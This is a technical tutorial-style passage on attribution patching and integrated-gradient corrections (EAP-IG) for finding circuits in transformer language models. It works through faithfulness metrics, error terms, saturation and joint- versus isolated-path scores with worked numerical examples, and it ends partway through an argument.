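# Integrated-gradient corrections to attribution patching for circuit finding

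## Circuits, patching and the first-order score

Attribution patching is a method for estimating how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a particular behaviour. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers mainly use it to find circuits, which are small subgraphs of a network's computation that account for one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Measuring each part's contribution exactly takes a separate run of the network for each part. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a single gradient calculation, but it is less accurate because a gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes. Integrated-gradient corrections average the gradient over several points between two inputs.

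### The model as a graph

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits through layers of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at each position separately. Each component takes a running total, the residual stream, as its input and adds its output vector to it. The total starts as the embedding, the vector that represents the token, so a component's input is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components.

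This additive structure gives the computation graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) use heads and MLPs as the nodes, with the embeddings at one end and the logits at the other. An edge from node u to node v represents what u's output contributes to v's input. Because the residual stream carries every output forward, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it, including those in distant layers.

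GPT-2 small, the model circuit researchers have studied most, has 32,491 edges. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A head has three inputs (query, key and value), so every earlier node has three edges to it. Of the total, 31,320 edges go to the heads, 1,014 to the MLPs and 157 to the logits. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, running from the inputs to the logits, that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. Researchers hope to find small circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a search algorithm that kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small for the task of completing a span of years.

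### Tasks as pairs of prompts

To isolate a behaviour, researchers write matched pairs of prompts and choose a metric. In subject–verb agreement (SVA), the clean input "The keys on the cabinet" leads the model to predict "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet" leads it to predict "is". The prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Components that respond to English text, or to the need for a verb, behave much the same on both, so comparing the two runs identifies the components that handle grammatical number.

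The metric M measures how much the output reflects the clean prompt rather than the corrupted one. For this pair, it is p(are) − p(is). Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all verbs that agree with the clean subject and subtract the probabilities of all verbs that do not. On their 2,000 examples, GPT-2 small scores 0.16 for clean inputs and −0.16 for corrupted ones.

Two other tasks are common in the literature. In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence mentions two people and has one of them act, and the model must name the other. After "Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". Greater-Than uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a two-digit number above 41. The table lists the six tasks on which Hanna and colleagues compare methods, with GPT-2 small's scores. The metric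 is a difference in logits for tasks with one right answer per prompt, and a difference in summed probabilities for tasks with several.

| Task | Clean input | Change in the corrupted input | Metric | M, clean | M, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mary and John; John gives to … | second "John" becomes a third name | logits | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| Greater-Than | from 1741 to 17… | start year ends in 01 | probabilities | 0.81 | −0.46 |
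| SVA | The keys on the cabinet | "keys" becomes "key" | probabilities | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Gender-Bias | The nurse said that | "nurse" becomes "man" | logits | 0.88 | −3.22 |
| Capital–Country | Tirana, the capital of | another capital | logits | 6.12 | −6.72 |
| Hypernymy | diamonds, and other | an item from another category | probabilities | 0.21 | −0.07 |

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures the effect of one component by experiment. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and stores every activation, then runs it on the clean input, overwrites the activation of one node n with its stored value, and lets everything downstream recompute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect as

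$$I(n) = L\big(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{corrupted}}))\big) - L(x^{\text{clean}}),$$

where L is the quantity of interest at the model's output and "do" marks an intervention. Averaging over many prompt pairs gives the node's effect on the task.

Patching an edge changes only what one node receives from another. Let z_u be the output of node u on the clean run and z'_u its output on the corrupted run. To patch the edge from u to v, the researcher subtracts z_u from the input of v and adds z'_u, while every other node still receives z_u. If u is a head that carries the information that "keys" is plural to the end of the sentence, and v is a late MLP that raises the logit of "are", this patch tests whether v depends directly on u. Patching u itself would also affect every other path from u to the output.

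Patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose either of two heads can produce the right verb alone. Corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing because the other still produces the verb, but restoring one of them in a corrupted run brings the verb back. The edge methods below approximate the first kind of patch, so even a perfect approximation would give both heads a low score.

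Every patch needs its own forward pass. Scoring all the edges of GPT-2 small takes 32,491 passes for one prompt pair, and about 32 million for the 1,000 IOI sentences that Hanna and colleagues use. ACDC works backwards from the logits and discards each edge whose removal changes the output distribution by less than a threshold, but it still tests the edges one at a time. Patching individual neurons takes far more passes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a 1,024-token prompt, because each neuron at each position is a separate node.

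### The first-order score

A gradient can stand in for all these passes. Let h_v be the input of node v on the clean run, and treat the loss L as a function of h_v, with everything downstream of v free to respond. Hanna and colleagues set L = −M, so that a rise in loss means a weaker behaviour. Patching the edge from u to v moves v's input from h_v to h_v + (z'_u − z_u). A Taylor expansion around the clean input gives

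$$L\big(h_v + (z'_u - z_u)\big) = L(h_v) + (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L + \text{terms of second order and higher},$$

where ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. Dropping the higher terms and moving L(h_v) to the left leaves an estimate of the patching effect:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L.$$

This is the edge attribution patching (EAP) score. It equals the true effect if the loss is linear in v's input between the two points. If the loss is nonlinear there, the score can be badly wrong, even zero for an edge with a large effect.

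In an invented example with two-dimensional activations, z_u = (1.0, 0.0), z'_u = (0.4, 0.2) and the gradient is (−0.05, 0.05). The activation difference is (−0.6, 0.2), so the score is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. Corrupting this edge should raise the loss, and so lower M, by about 0.04, an eighth of the 0.32 gap between the clean and corrupted SVA scores. A negative score would mean that the edge works against the behaviour.

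The computational saving comes from h_v being a sum. Changing one term changes the sum by the same amount, so a single gradient at v's input serves every edge that enters v. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) shows this in an appendix. One backward pass computes the gradients at all node inputs. Each prompt pair therefore needs a forward pass on the corrupted input to get the z'_u, a forward pass on the clean input to get the z_u, and a backward pass from the clean loss. Each edge's score is then a dot product, and a matrix multiplication computes them all.

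Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the graph has. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes. Patching each edge of GPT-2 small separately takes 32,491 forward passes, about 8,000 times as many.

Nanda proposed applying this approximation to patching in *Attribution Patching*, a 2023 write-up of a project he had begun at Anthropic. Kramár and colleagues trace the underlying expansion to earlier work by Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017). Nanda's version patches clean activations into the corrupted run and takes the gradient there, which is the reverse of the formula above. He also sketched the formula for edges. Syed and colleagues named the edge version, turned it into an algorithm and tested it against circuits that people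 had found by hand. The algorithm scores every edge, averages the scores over prompt pairs and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, with activation patching then used to check the most promising candidates. Overrating a component does little harm because the check reveals the error, but an underrated component is never checked. Much of the later work on improving the first-order score tries to recover these underrated components.

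### Faithfulness

Scores only rank edges, so whether the chosen edges make a good circuit has to be tested separately. Syed and colleagues measure this by overlap, the share of edges in common with a reference circuit. Hanna and colleagues instead measure faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted value.

Let i_e be 1 if edge e is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The test runs the model on the clean input but sets the input of every node v to

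$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \,\big].$$

Here z_u is the output of node u on the current, partly corrupted run, so corrupting one edge also affects the nodes downstream. z'_u is the output of u on an ordinary run on the corrupted input. The formula reproduces the clean run when every i_e is 1 and the corrupted run when every i_e is 0. Other studies use average activations or zeros in place of z'_u, which can change the result.

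Metrics have different ranges on different tasks, so the raw score needs rescaling. If m is the metric under this intervention, b the full model's score on clean inputs and b' its score on corrupted inputs, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

On SVA, b is 0.16 and b' is −0.16. A circuit with m = 0.12 has a faithfulness of 0.28 / 0.32 = 87.5%, just above the 85% target that Hanna and colleagues set for circuits with 1–2% of the edges.

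A faithfulness of 0 corresponds to the corrupted run, which favours the wrong answer on most of these tasks. A circuit with no preference between singular and plural verbs (m = 0) therefore scores 0.5 on SVA. By the baselines in the table, a circuit with m = 0 would score about zero on IOI, where the corrupted run favours neither name, and 0.79 on Gender-Bias. A faithfulness of 0.8 is therefore a strong result on IOI but a weak one on Gender-Bias, where it barely exceeds the score for having no preference.

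Scores can also exceed 1, because some components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the whole model.

### Scores over all circuit sizes

Faithfulness belongs to one circuit of one size, whereas a method that ranks edges yields a circuit at every size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore plot faithfulness against size and measure areas. Write C_k for the circuit that a method selects when it may keep a proportion k of the edges, and f for faithfulness, with the logit difference as the metric:

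$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. To estimate these areas, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). Besides IOI, their tasks are two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the grade-school science questions of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

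The two measures differ when faithfulness rises above 1. CPR rewards the excess, so it favours methods that find components with a positive effect. CMD penalises it, because a circuit that outperforms the model is not a good description of what the model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on the same benchmark, where one method has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. Since k runs from 0 to 1, CPR is average faithfulness, so that method's circuits on average preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did.

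If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include half the edges, and faithfulness then rises linearly to 1, its CMD is about 0.75 and its CPR about 0.25. Both scores are poor. Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of 0.75 for randomly scored edges on IOI in GPT-2 small.

CMD is less sensitive than it looks when scores are near zero, because circuits small enough for a person to study, with 2% of the edges or fewer, occupy only a fiftieth of the horizontal axis. A method that failed completely up to 2% of the edges and was perfect from 5% onwards would still have a CMD of about 0.03.

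## Where a single gradient misjudges a component

Because transformers contain many non-linear steps, the first-order score is usually somewhat wrong, and for some components it is wrong by a large factor.

### The error term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts. Let a be a component's activation on the clean run and a + δ its activation on the corrupted run. M(a) is the output metric as a function of this one activation. In this notation the true patching effect is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a), the first-order score is Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ, and the error is

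$$E = \Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at the clean activation. It describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The product δᵀHδ equals the curvature of M in the direction of the patch times the squared length of δ. The remainder Φ(δ) contains the higher-order terms, and it is zero if the curvature stays constant along the path from the clean activation to the patched one.

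These effects are changes in M, so they have the opposite sign to the loss-based scores above. A negative Δ means that corrupting the component weakens the behaviour.

Doubling δ doubles the score but quadruples the quadratic term, so the relative error tends to grow with the size of the change. The remainder Φ(δ) can grow faster still. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the path, then |Φ(δ)| is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6.

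### Two small cases

Take a component with a one-dimensional activation and let M(a) = min(a, 1). The metric rises with a up to a = 1 and is flat beyond it. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted activation is 0, then δ = −2. The slope at 2 is zero, so the score is 0, but the true effect is M(0) − M(2) = −1. This is saturation: the clean run has more of the component than it needs, so a small reduction changes nothing and a large one removes the behaviour. The second derivative at 2 is also zero, which puts the whole error in the remainder. (The kink at a = 1 breaks the smoothness that the bound on Φ requires, but a smooth curve of the same shape causes the same problem.)

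Taking the gradient on the corrupted run would not solve this. The slope at 0 is 1 and the activation rises by 2, so the score for restoring the component would be 2, twice the true effect of 1.

A gradient can also give a large score to a component with no effect. Let M(a) = a², with a clean activation of 1 and a corrupted activation of −1. The slope at 1 is 2 and δ is again −2, so the score is −4, but the true effect is (−1)² − 1² = 0. Since H = 2, the quadratic term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, and the remainder is zero. Adding the quadratic term therefore corrects this score but not the saturated component's, while averaging the gradient along the path corrects both.

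### Non-linear steps in a transformer

Saturation is common in attention. A head takes the dot product of a query with every key, and a softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its dot product with the query, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the sigmoid's input is 6 for the clean key, which gives a weight of 0.998, and −2 for the corrupted key, which gives a weight of 0.12. The weight falls by 0.88. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is 0.02, which is too small by a factor of 44.

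In 2024 Kramár and colleagues identified saturation as one of two main causes of false negatives, which are components with a large effect but a low score. They compared scores with true effects in Pythia-12B, an open language model, on a pair of prompts that ask which country a city is in. Many of the worst false negatives were queries and keys, and patching these often changed the attention weights substantially. They then recomputed the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and used the gradient only for later steps. This sharply reduced the number of false negatives, which is good evidence that the softmax had caused them.

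Layer normalisation causes a different error. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention layer and MLP. A simplified version is dividing a two-dimensional vector by its length. If the clean vector is (1, 0) and the corrupted vector is (0, 1), the normalised vector changes by (−1, 1). But making the clean vector slightly longer or shorter leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the derivative along the first axis is zero there. The linear estimate of the change is therefore (0, 1), which adds the corrupted direction without removing the clean one.

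This matters most for patches that replace a large part of the residual stream, since patching one head usually changes the stream's direction only slightly. Nanda observed that large patches tend to change the vector's direction but preserve its length, and he recommended treating the length as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, this gives the exact answer. Kramár and colleagues expected the change to help with residual-stream nodes but left testing it to later work.

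MLP neurons apply a curved activation function to their input. GELU, a common choice, is almost flat for strongly negative inputs, so a neuron that is off on the clean run and on in the corrupted run can have a gradient near zero at its input, and a score computed there can miss the neuron's effect. Patching the neuron's output has the same true effect as patching its input, but scoring at the output avoids a linear approximation of the activation function, so Kramár and colleagues scored neurons there. They also noted that a logit difference suits the method better than a log probability because it is linear in the final logits.

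A second cause of false negatives is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later components that counteract its direct effect. Suppose a head raises the logit of the right answer by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later head, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

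Blocking the gradient through a layer disrupts cancellation, so Kramár and colleagues tested for it by blocking one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting scores. The three neurons they highlighted as most improved had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two ratios are well above the median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect, as cancellation predicts. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between indirect paths. Cancellation also depended on the prompt pair, and blocking layers helped less when scores were averaged over many pairs.

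### Metrics with no slope on the clean run

Some metrics give a zero gradient whatever the network does. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. Conmy and colleagues recommend it for activation patching because it works for any task. The researcher compares the patched output with the clean output and does not need to list right and wrong answers. Hanna and colleagues point out that the first-order score does not work with KL divergence.

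Let p be the clean output distribution, q the patched one, and ℓ_i the logit of token i on the patched run. Then

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial \ell_i} = q_i - p_i.$$

When the metric is the KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) between the clean output distribution p and the patched distribution q, the first-order score is zero for every edge. The score takes its gradient on the clean run, where q = p. KL divergence is never negative, so it is at its minimum there, and its derivative is zero for every logit and therefore, by the chain rule, for every component. The effect of any patch lies entirely in the higher-order terms that the score drops. For example, if a patch changes the probabilities of two tokens from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.19 but the score is still 0. Path-averaged scores can use KL divergence because the gradient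 is generally not zero between the clean and corrupted inputs.

Using training loss as the metric causes a related problem. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that attribution patching can anti-correlate with measured effects once a model has finished training. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets, with five random seeds. For each of ten components, McCann replaced the activation with its mean over the data and compared the change in loss with the first-order prediction. The correlations for the five seeds were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585. In Pythia-70m, the correlation across the six blocks was 0.05, and the predictions were 10 to 100 times too small.

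Ten components are too few to establish a negative correlation. With ten, a correlation must reach about 0.63 in either direction to differ from zero at the 5% level, and only one of the five correlations does, barely. The results fit better with no relationship than with a negative one.

There is also a reason to expect no relationship in this design. Training adjusts a component's output weights and bias until small changes to them no longer reduce the average loss. Moving the component's output slightly towards its average is equivalent to shrinking those weights and shifting the bias. Its first-order effect on the average loss is therefore close to zero after training, however important the component is. (The bracket model has no biases, so there the argument is only approximate.)

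Circuit studies usually measure differences in logits or probabilities, which have no minimum on the clean run. First-order scores do carry information when the replacement activations come from a matched prompt. Zhang and Wang rank attention heads by score and by true effect on several tasks, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranges from 0.35 to 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

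### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang also measure the size of the errors by patching each component and comparing the result with its score. In the main comparison, they corrupt factual prompts by replacing one token with a random one and use the log probability of the correct next token as the metric. The table gives the median relative error for each type of component.

| Component | Median error | Models |
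|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1–7.4% | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B |
| MLP neurons, after the activation function | 4.3–6.2% | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| MLP neurons, before the activation function | 32.8–35.4% | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| Residual stream | 42.1–45.4% | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 45.6% | Qwen2.5-1.5B |

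The error also depends on the kind of corruption. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error rises from 7.4% to 16.1% when the replacement activations come from a different prompt, and to 18.3% when they are zeros.

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compare the curvature of the activation function, |f″(z)| at input z, with the second derivative of M with respect to z through the whole network. The second derivative of M was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two quantities were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with f″(z) produced errors above 750%, far larger than the errors in the uncorrected scores.

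This comparison does not settle where the error comes from. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M''(f)\, f'(z)^2 + M'(f)\, f''(z),$$

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The first term is downstream curvature, and the second is local curvature multiplied by the downstream gradient M′(f). Zhang and Wang's local estimate, ½f″(z)δ², leaves out that multiplier. It would therefore correlate poorly with the full second derivative even if the local term dominated.

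In Pythia-2.8B, scoring a neuron after its activation function instead of before it reduces the median error from 35.4% to 6.2%, although the patch has the same true effect. This suggests that the local term is large for neurons, and that most of the typical error for a neuron's input comes from the neuron's own activation function.

The downstream explanation works better for attention heads. A head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so any error in its score must arise later in the network. In GPT-2 small, the median estimated L₃ for attention heads falls from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which has little of the network after it. Gemma-2-2B shows no such trend. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction uses the full second derivative, so it does not depend on which term is larger.

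The median error can be low even when errors are large on the few components that matter most. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the mean error for the five heads with the largest true effects is 18% of the range of true effects. The clearest individual failure is head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero). Its true effect over 50 prompts is 0.765, which ranks it 7th of 144 heads, but its first-order score is 0.174, which ranks it 27th. It is the only one of the 20 heads with the largest true effects that is not also among the 20 with the highest first-order scores. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but more than half of the error remains. Zhang and Wang attribute such underestimates to heads with large clean activations, which change a great deal when the names in the prompt change.

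## Averaging the gradient along a path: what it recovers and what it does not

When only one component's activation changes, averaging the gradient over the whole range between its clean and corrupted values removes the error in its first-order score. Practical methods change all the components' activations together so that a few gradient calculations can serve all of them. The resulting averages therefore don't measure the effect of patching one component.

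### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to measure how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, contributes to a network's prediction. The method compares the input with a baseline, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. In circuit finding, the baseline is the corrupted prompt.

Let x be the clean values of the features, x′ the corrupted values and M the output metric. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the corrupted values to the clean ones. The score of feature i is

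$$s_i = (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

The integral is the average gradient along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues multiply it by x_i − x′_i, which reverses the sign. With the order above, a negative score means that corrupting the feature weakens the behaviour.

The scores of all the features add up to M(x′) − M(x), the total change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, but a complete circuit is something else (one that leaves out no component that matters), so "sum property" is a safer name. To prove it, write g(t) for the value of M at the point x′ + t(x − x′). By the chain rule,

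$$g'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big).$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is M(x) − M(x′). Term i of the sum integrates to −s_i, so the scores add up to M(x′) − M(x). The proof still holds if M has kinks, as long as M is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere.

A computer replaces the integral with a Riemann sum, the average over m evenly spaced points:

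$$s_i \approx (x'_i - x_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

The points start one step away from the corrupted values and end at the clean ones. With m = 1, the formula uses only the gradient on the clean run and gives the first-order score.

For the saturated component from the previous section, M(a) = min(a, 1) with a going from 2 to 0, the sum converges to the true effect of −1 as m grows. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to show that plain gradients can give zero to a feature that matters.) With m = 3, the points are 0.67, 1.33 and 2, where the slopes are 1, 0 and 0. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives −0.67. Five points give −0.8 and fifteen give −0.93. For odd m, the error is 1/m.

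Averaging the gradients at the two ends does better here. The slope is 0 at the clean end and 1 at the corrupted end, so the mean is 0.5 and the score is exactly −1. The score is exact only because the kink at a = 1 happens to lie halfway along the path. If the clean activation were 4, the true effect would still be −1, but averaging the two ends would give −2. The Riemann sum would also be less accurate, since the slope would be non-zero on only a quarter of the path. It would give 0 with three points, all of which miss that quarter, and −0.8 with fifteen, but it would still approach −1 as m grows.

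Averaging also corrects the opposite error in the earlier example, where M(a) = a², a goes from 1 to −1, and the true effect is 0. The slopes on either side of zero cancel over the full path, so the integral is 0. A five-point sum still gives −0.8 because it includes the clean end but not the corrupted one.

### Moving one component at a time

On an isolated path, one component moves from its clean to its corrupted activation while the others keep their clean values, apart from whatever changes downstream as a result. M then depends on that component alone. The sum property has only the component's own coordinates to add up, so their total equals

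$$M(a + \delta) - M(a),$$

which is the component's exact patching effect. The function between the two ends can be as non-linear as it likes.

Zhang and Wang compute isolated-path scores for attention heads and treat their accuracy as the best that a gradient method could reach. On IOI in GPT-2 small, using ten points along the path reduces the mean error for the five most important heads from 18% to 3.3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the error is 17% with ten points and 18% with 35. Using more points should bring the sum closer to the exact effect, so the number of points probably does not explain the remaining error in Pythia-410M.

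This exactness has little practical value, because activation patching gives the same number with one forward pass. An isolated path takes m forward and backward passes for every component. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, ten points require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Path averaging saves computation only if many components share each pass.

### Moving all components together

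On a joint path, all the components move from clean to corrupted at once, so each point takes one forward and one backward pass, however many components there are. The sum property still fixes the total of the scores, but a component's score may no longer equal its patching effect.

Two small functions of inputs a and b show the difference. Both inputs are 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. The function min(a + b, 1) acts like an OR gate, since either input alone keeps the output at 1. The product ab acts like an AND gate, since corrupting either input lowers the output to 0. Corrupting both inputs lowers the output of each function from 1 to 0. The table gives the scores for a, which by symmetry are also the scores for b.

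| | min(a + b, 1) | ab |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching a alone | 0 | −1 |
| First-order score of a | 0 | −1 |
| Isolated-path score of a | 0 | −1 |
| Joint-path score of a | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change when both inputs are corrupted | −1 | −1 |

On the joint path, a and b both equal t. The slope of min(a + b, 1) with respect to a is 1 when t is below 0.5 and 0 when t is above it, so it averages 0.5. The slope of ab with respect to a is b, which equals t, so it also averages 0.5. Multiplying each average by the change in a, which is −1, gives −0.5 in both cases.

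Joint-path scores therefore split credit between redundant components that one-at-a-time patching misses. If the two inputs of the OR gate are heads, a circuit built from patching effects would leave both out, and the behaviour would disappear in the faithfulness test. Joint-path scores give each head half the credit, so both could enter the circuit.

If any one of n redundant heads is enough, each receives a share of −1/n, so ten heads receive −0.1 each and may all fall below the cut-off. Joint-path scores also underrate the inputs of an AND gate. Losing either input removes the gate's whole output, yet a third component with an independent effect of −0.6 would outrank both. The OR and AND gates receive identical scores, so the scores alone cannot distinguish them. Patching can distinguish them, because restoring input a alone in the corrupted run returns the output to 1 for the OR gate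 and leaves it at 0 for the AND gate.

For a metric with constant curvature, the gap between the two kinds of score has a simple form. Let δ_i be the change in component i and H_ij the block of second derivatives that links components i and j. Integrating the gradient along each path gives

$$s_i^{\text{joint}} = s_i^{\text{isolated}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

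Each pair of components has an interaction term δᵢᵀH_ijδ_j, and the joint path adds half of it to each component's score. For the product ab, the cross-derivative is 1 and both changes are −1, so the interaction is 1 and each score rises from −1 to −0.5. Zhang and Wang criticise joint-path scores for mixing such interactions into the effects of individual components. This objection is fair if the scores are meant to approximate patching effects, but the interactions matter when the scores are used to choose a set of components to keep.

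Mathematical arguments for integrated gradients do not settle which kind of score is better for circuits. Any route from baseline to input defines a path method. Sundararajan and colleagues cite Friedman's 2004 theorem, from the economics of cost sharing, that only path methods have the sum property and also meet three other conditions: networks that compute the same function get the same scores, a feature with no influence gets zero, and scores combine linearly when networks do. They add that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

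The sum property rules out one-at-a-time patching, whose effects add up to 0 for the OR gate and −2 for the AND gate. Requiring this property assumes that scores should divide up a total. Methods that divide the total can still disagree. Suppose the metric is min(a, b), and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, a is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the inputs one after another and averages over every order, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

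### The EAP-IG score

Hanna and colleagues applied integrated gradients to edges in a method they named EAP-IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They move the input embeddings in a straight line and let the network compute everything else. Let e be the embeddings of the whole clean prompt, e′ those of the corrupted prompt, and e_k = e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) the blend at step k. The score of the edge from node u to node v is

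$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L(e_k).$$

Here ∇_v L(e_k) is the gradient of the loss L = −M with respect to the input of v when the network runs on the blend e_k. The activation difference is the same as in EAP, and only the gradient changes. To compute the scores, a researcher runs the network forwards and backwards on each of the m blends, averages the gradients at every node's input, and takes the dot product of each edge's activation difference with the averaged gradient. Other implementations interpolate activations inside the network instead of the input embeddings.

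Every activation changes as the embeddings move, so this is a joint path. The argument below uses the formula, not experiments, to derive how much of the sum property still holds.

Take the edges that leave the embedding node first. The output of this node is e itself, and the loss depends on e only through these edges. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to e is therefore the sum of ∇_v L over all the nodes v that the edges enter. Adding up their scores gives

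$$\sum_v \text{score}(\text{emb},v) = (e' - e)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L(e_k) \;\longrightarrow\; L(e') - L(e) \quad \text{as } m \to \infty.$$

This is ordinary integrated gradients applied to the embeddings, so the sum of these edges' scores approaches the total change in loss as the number of steps, m, grows. On SVA in GPT-2 small, the scores should add up to about 0.32. Researchers can compare the sum with the total change to check whether m is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the same check for integrated gradients in general, with more steps if the two values differ.

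Edges that leave later nodes have no such guarantee. Write z_u(t) for the output of u at point t on the path. To preserve the sum property, the score would have to multiply each gradient by how fast the activation is moving at that point:

$$c(u,v) = -\int_0^1 \Big(\frac{dz_u}{dt}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_v L\;dt.$$

Suppose a set of edges cuts the graph in two, so that every route from the embeddings to the logits crosses exactly one of them. The values c(u, v) over that set add up to the total change in loss. The 157 edges into the logits form such a set. EAP-IG instead multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change. The two calculations agree when z_u moves in a straight line at constant speed, as the embeddings do by construction. A later activation generally follows a curve, because the layers before it are non-linear. The difference is

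$$c(u,v) - \text{score}(u,v) = -\,\text{Cov}_t\Big(\frac{dz_u}{dt},\, \nabla_v L\Big),$$

where the covariance is taken over points on the path and summed over the coordinates of the activation. The EAP-IG score is off by a large amount when an activation moves fastest where the loss is most (or least) sensitive to it.

A chain with one intermediate node shows the error. Let the embedding e be a single number that is 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. Node u computes z = e², and the metric is M = z². Corrupting the input lowers M from 1 to 0, which raises the loss by 1. For the edge from the embedding to u, the average gradient of the loss is −1, so the score is 1, which is correct. For the edge from u to the output, the gradient is −2z = −2t², where t is the embedding's value along the path. This averages −2/3, so the score is 0.67. But patching this edge also raises the loss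 by 1, because the whole change passes through it.

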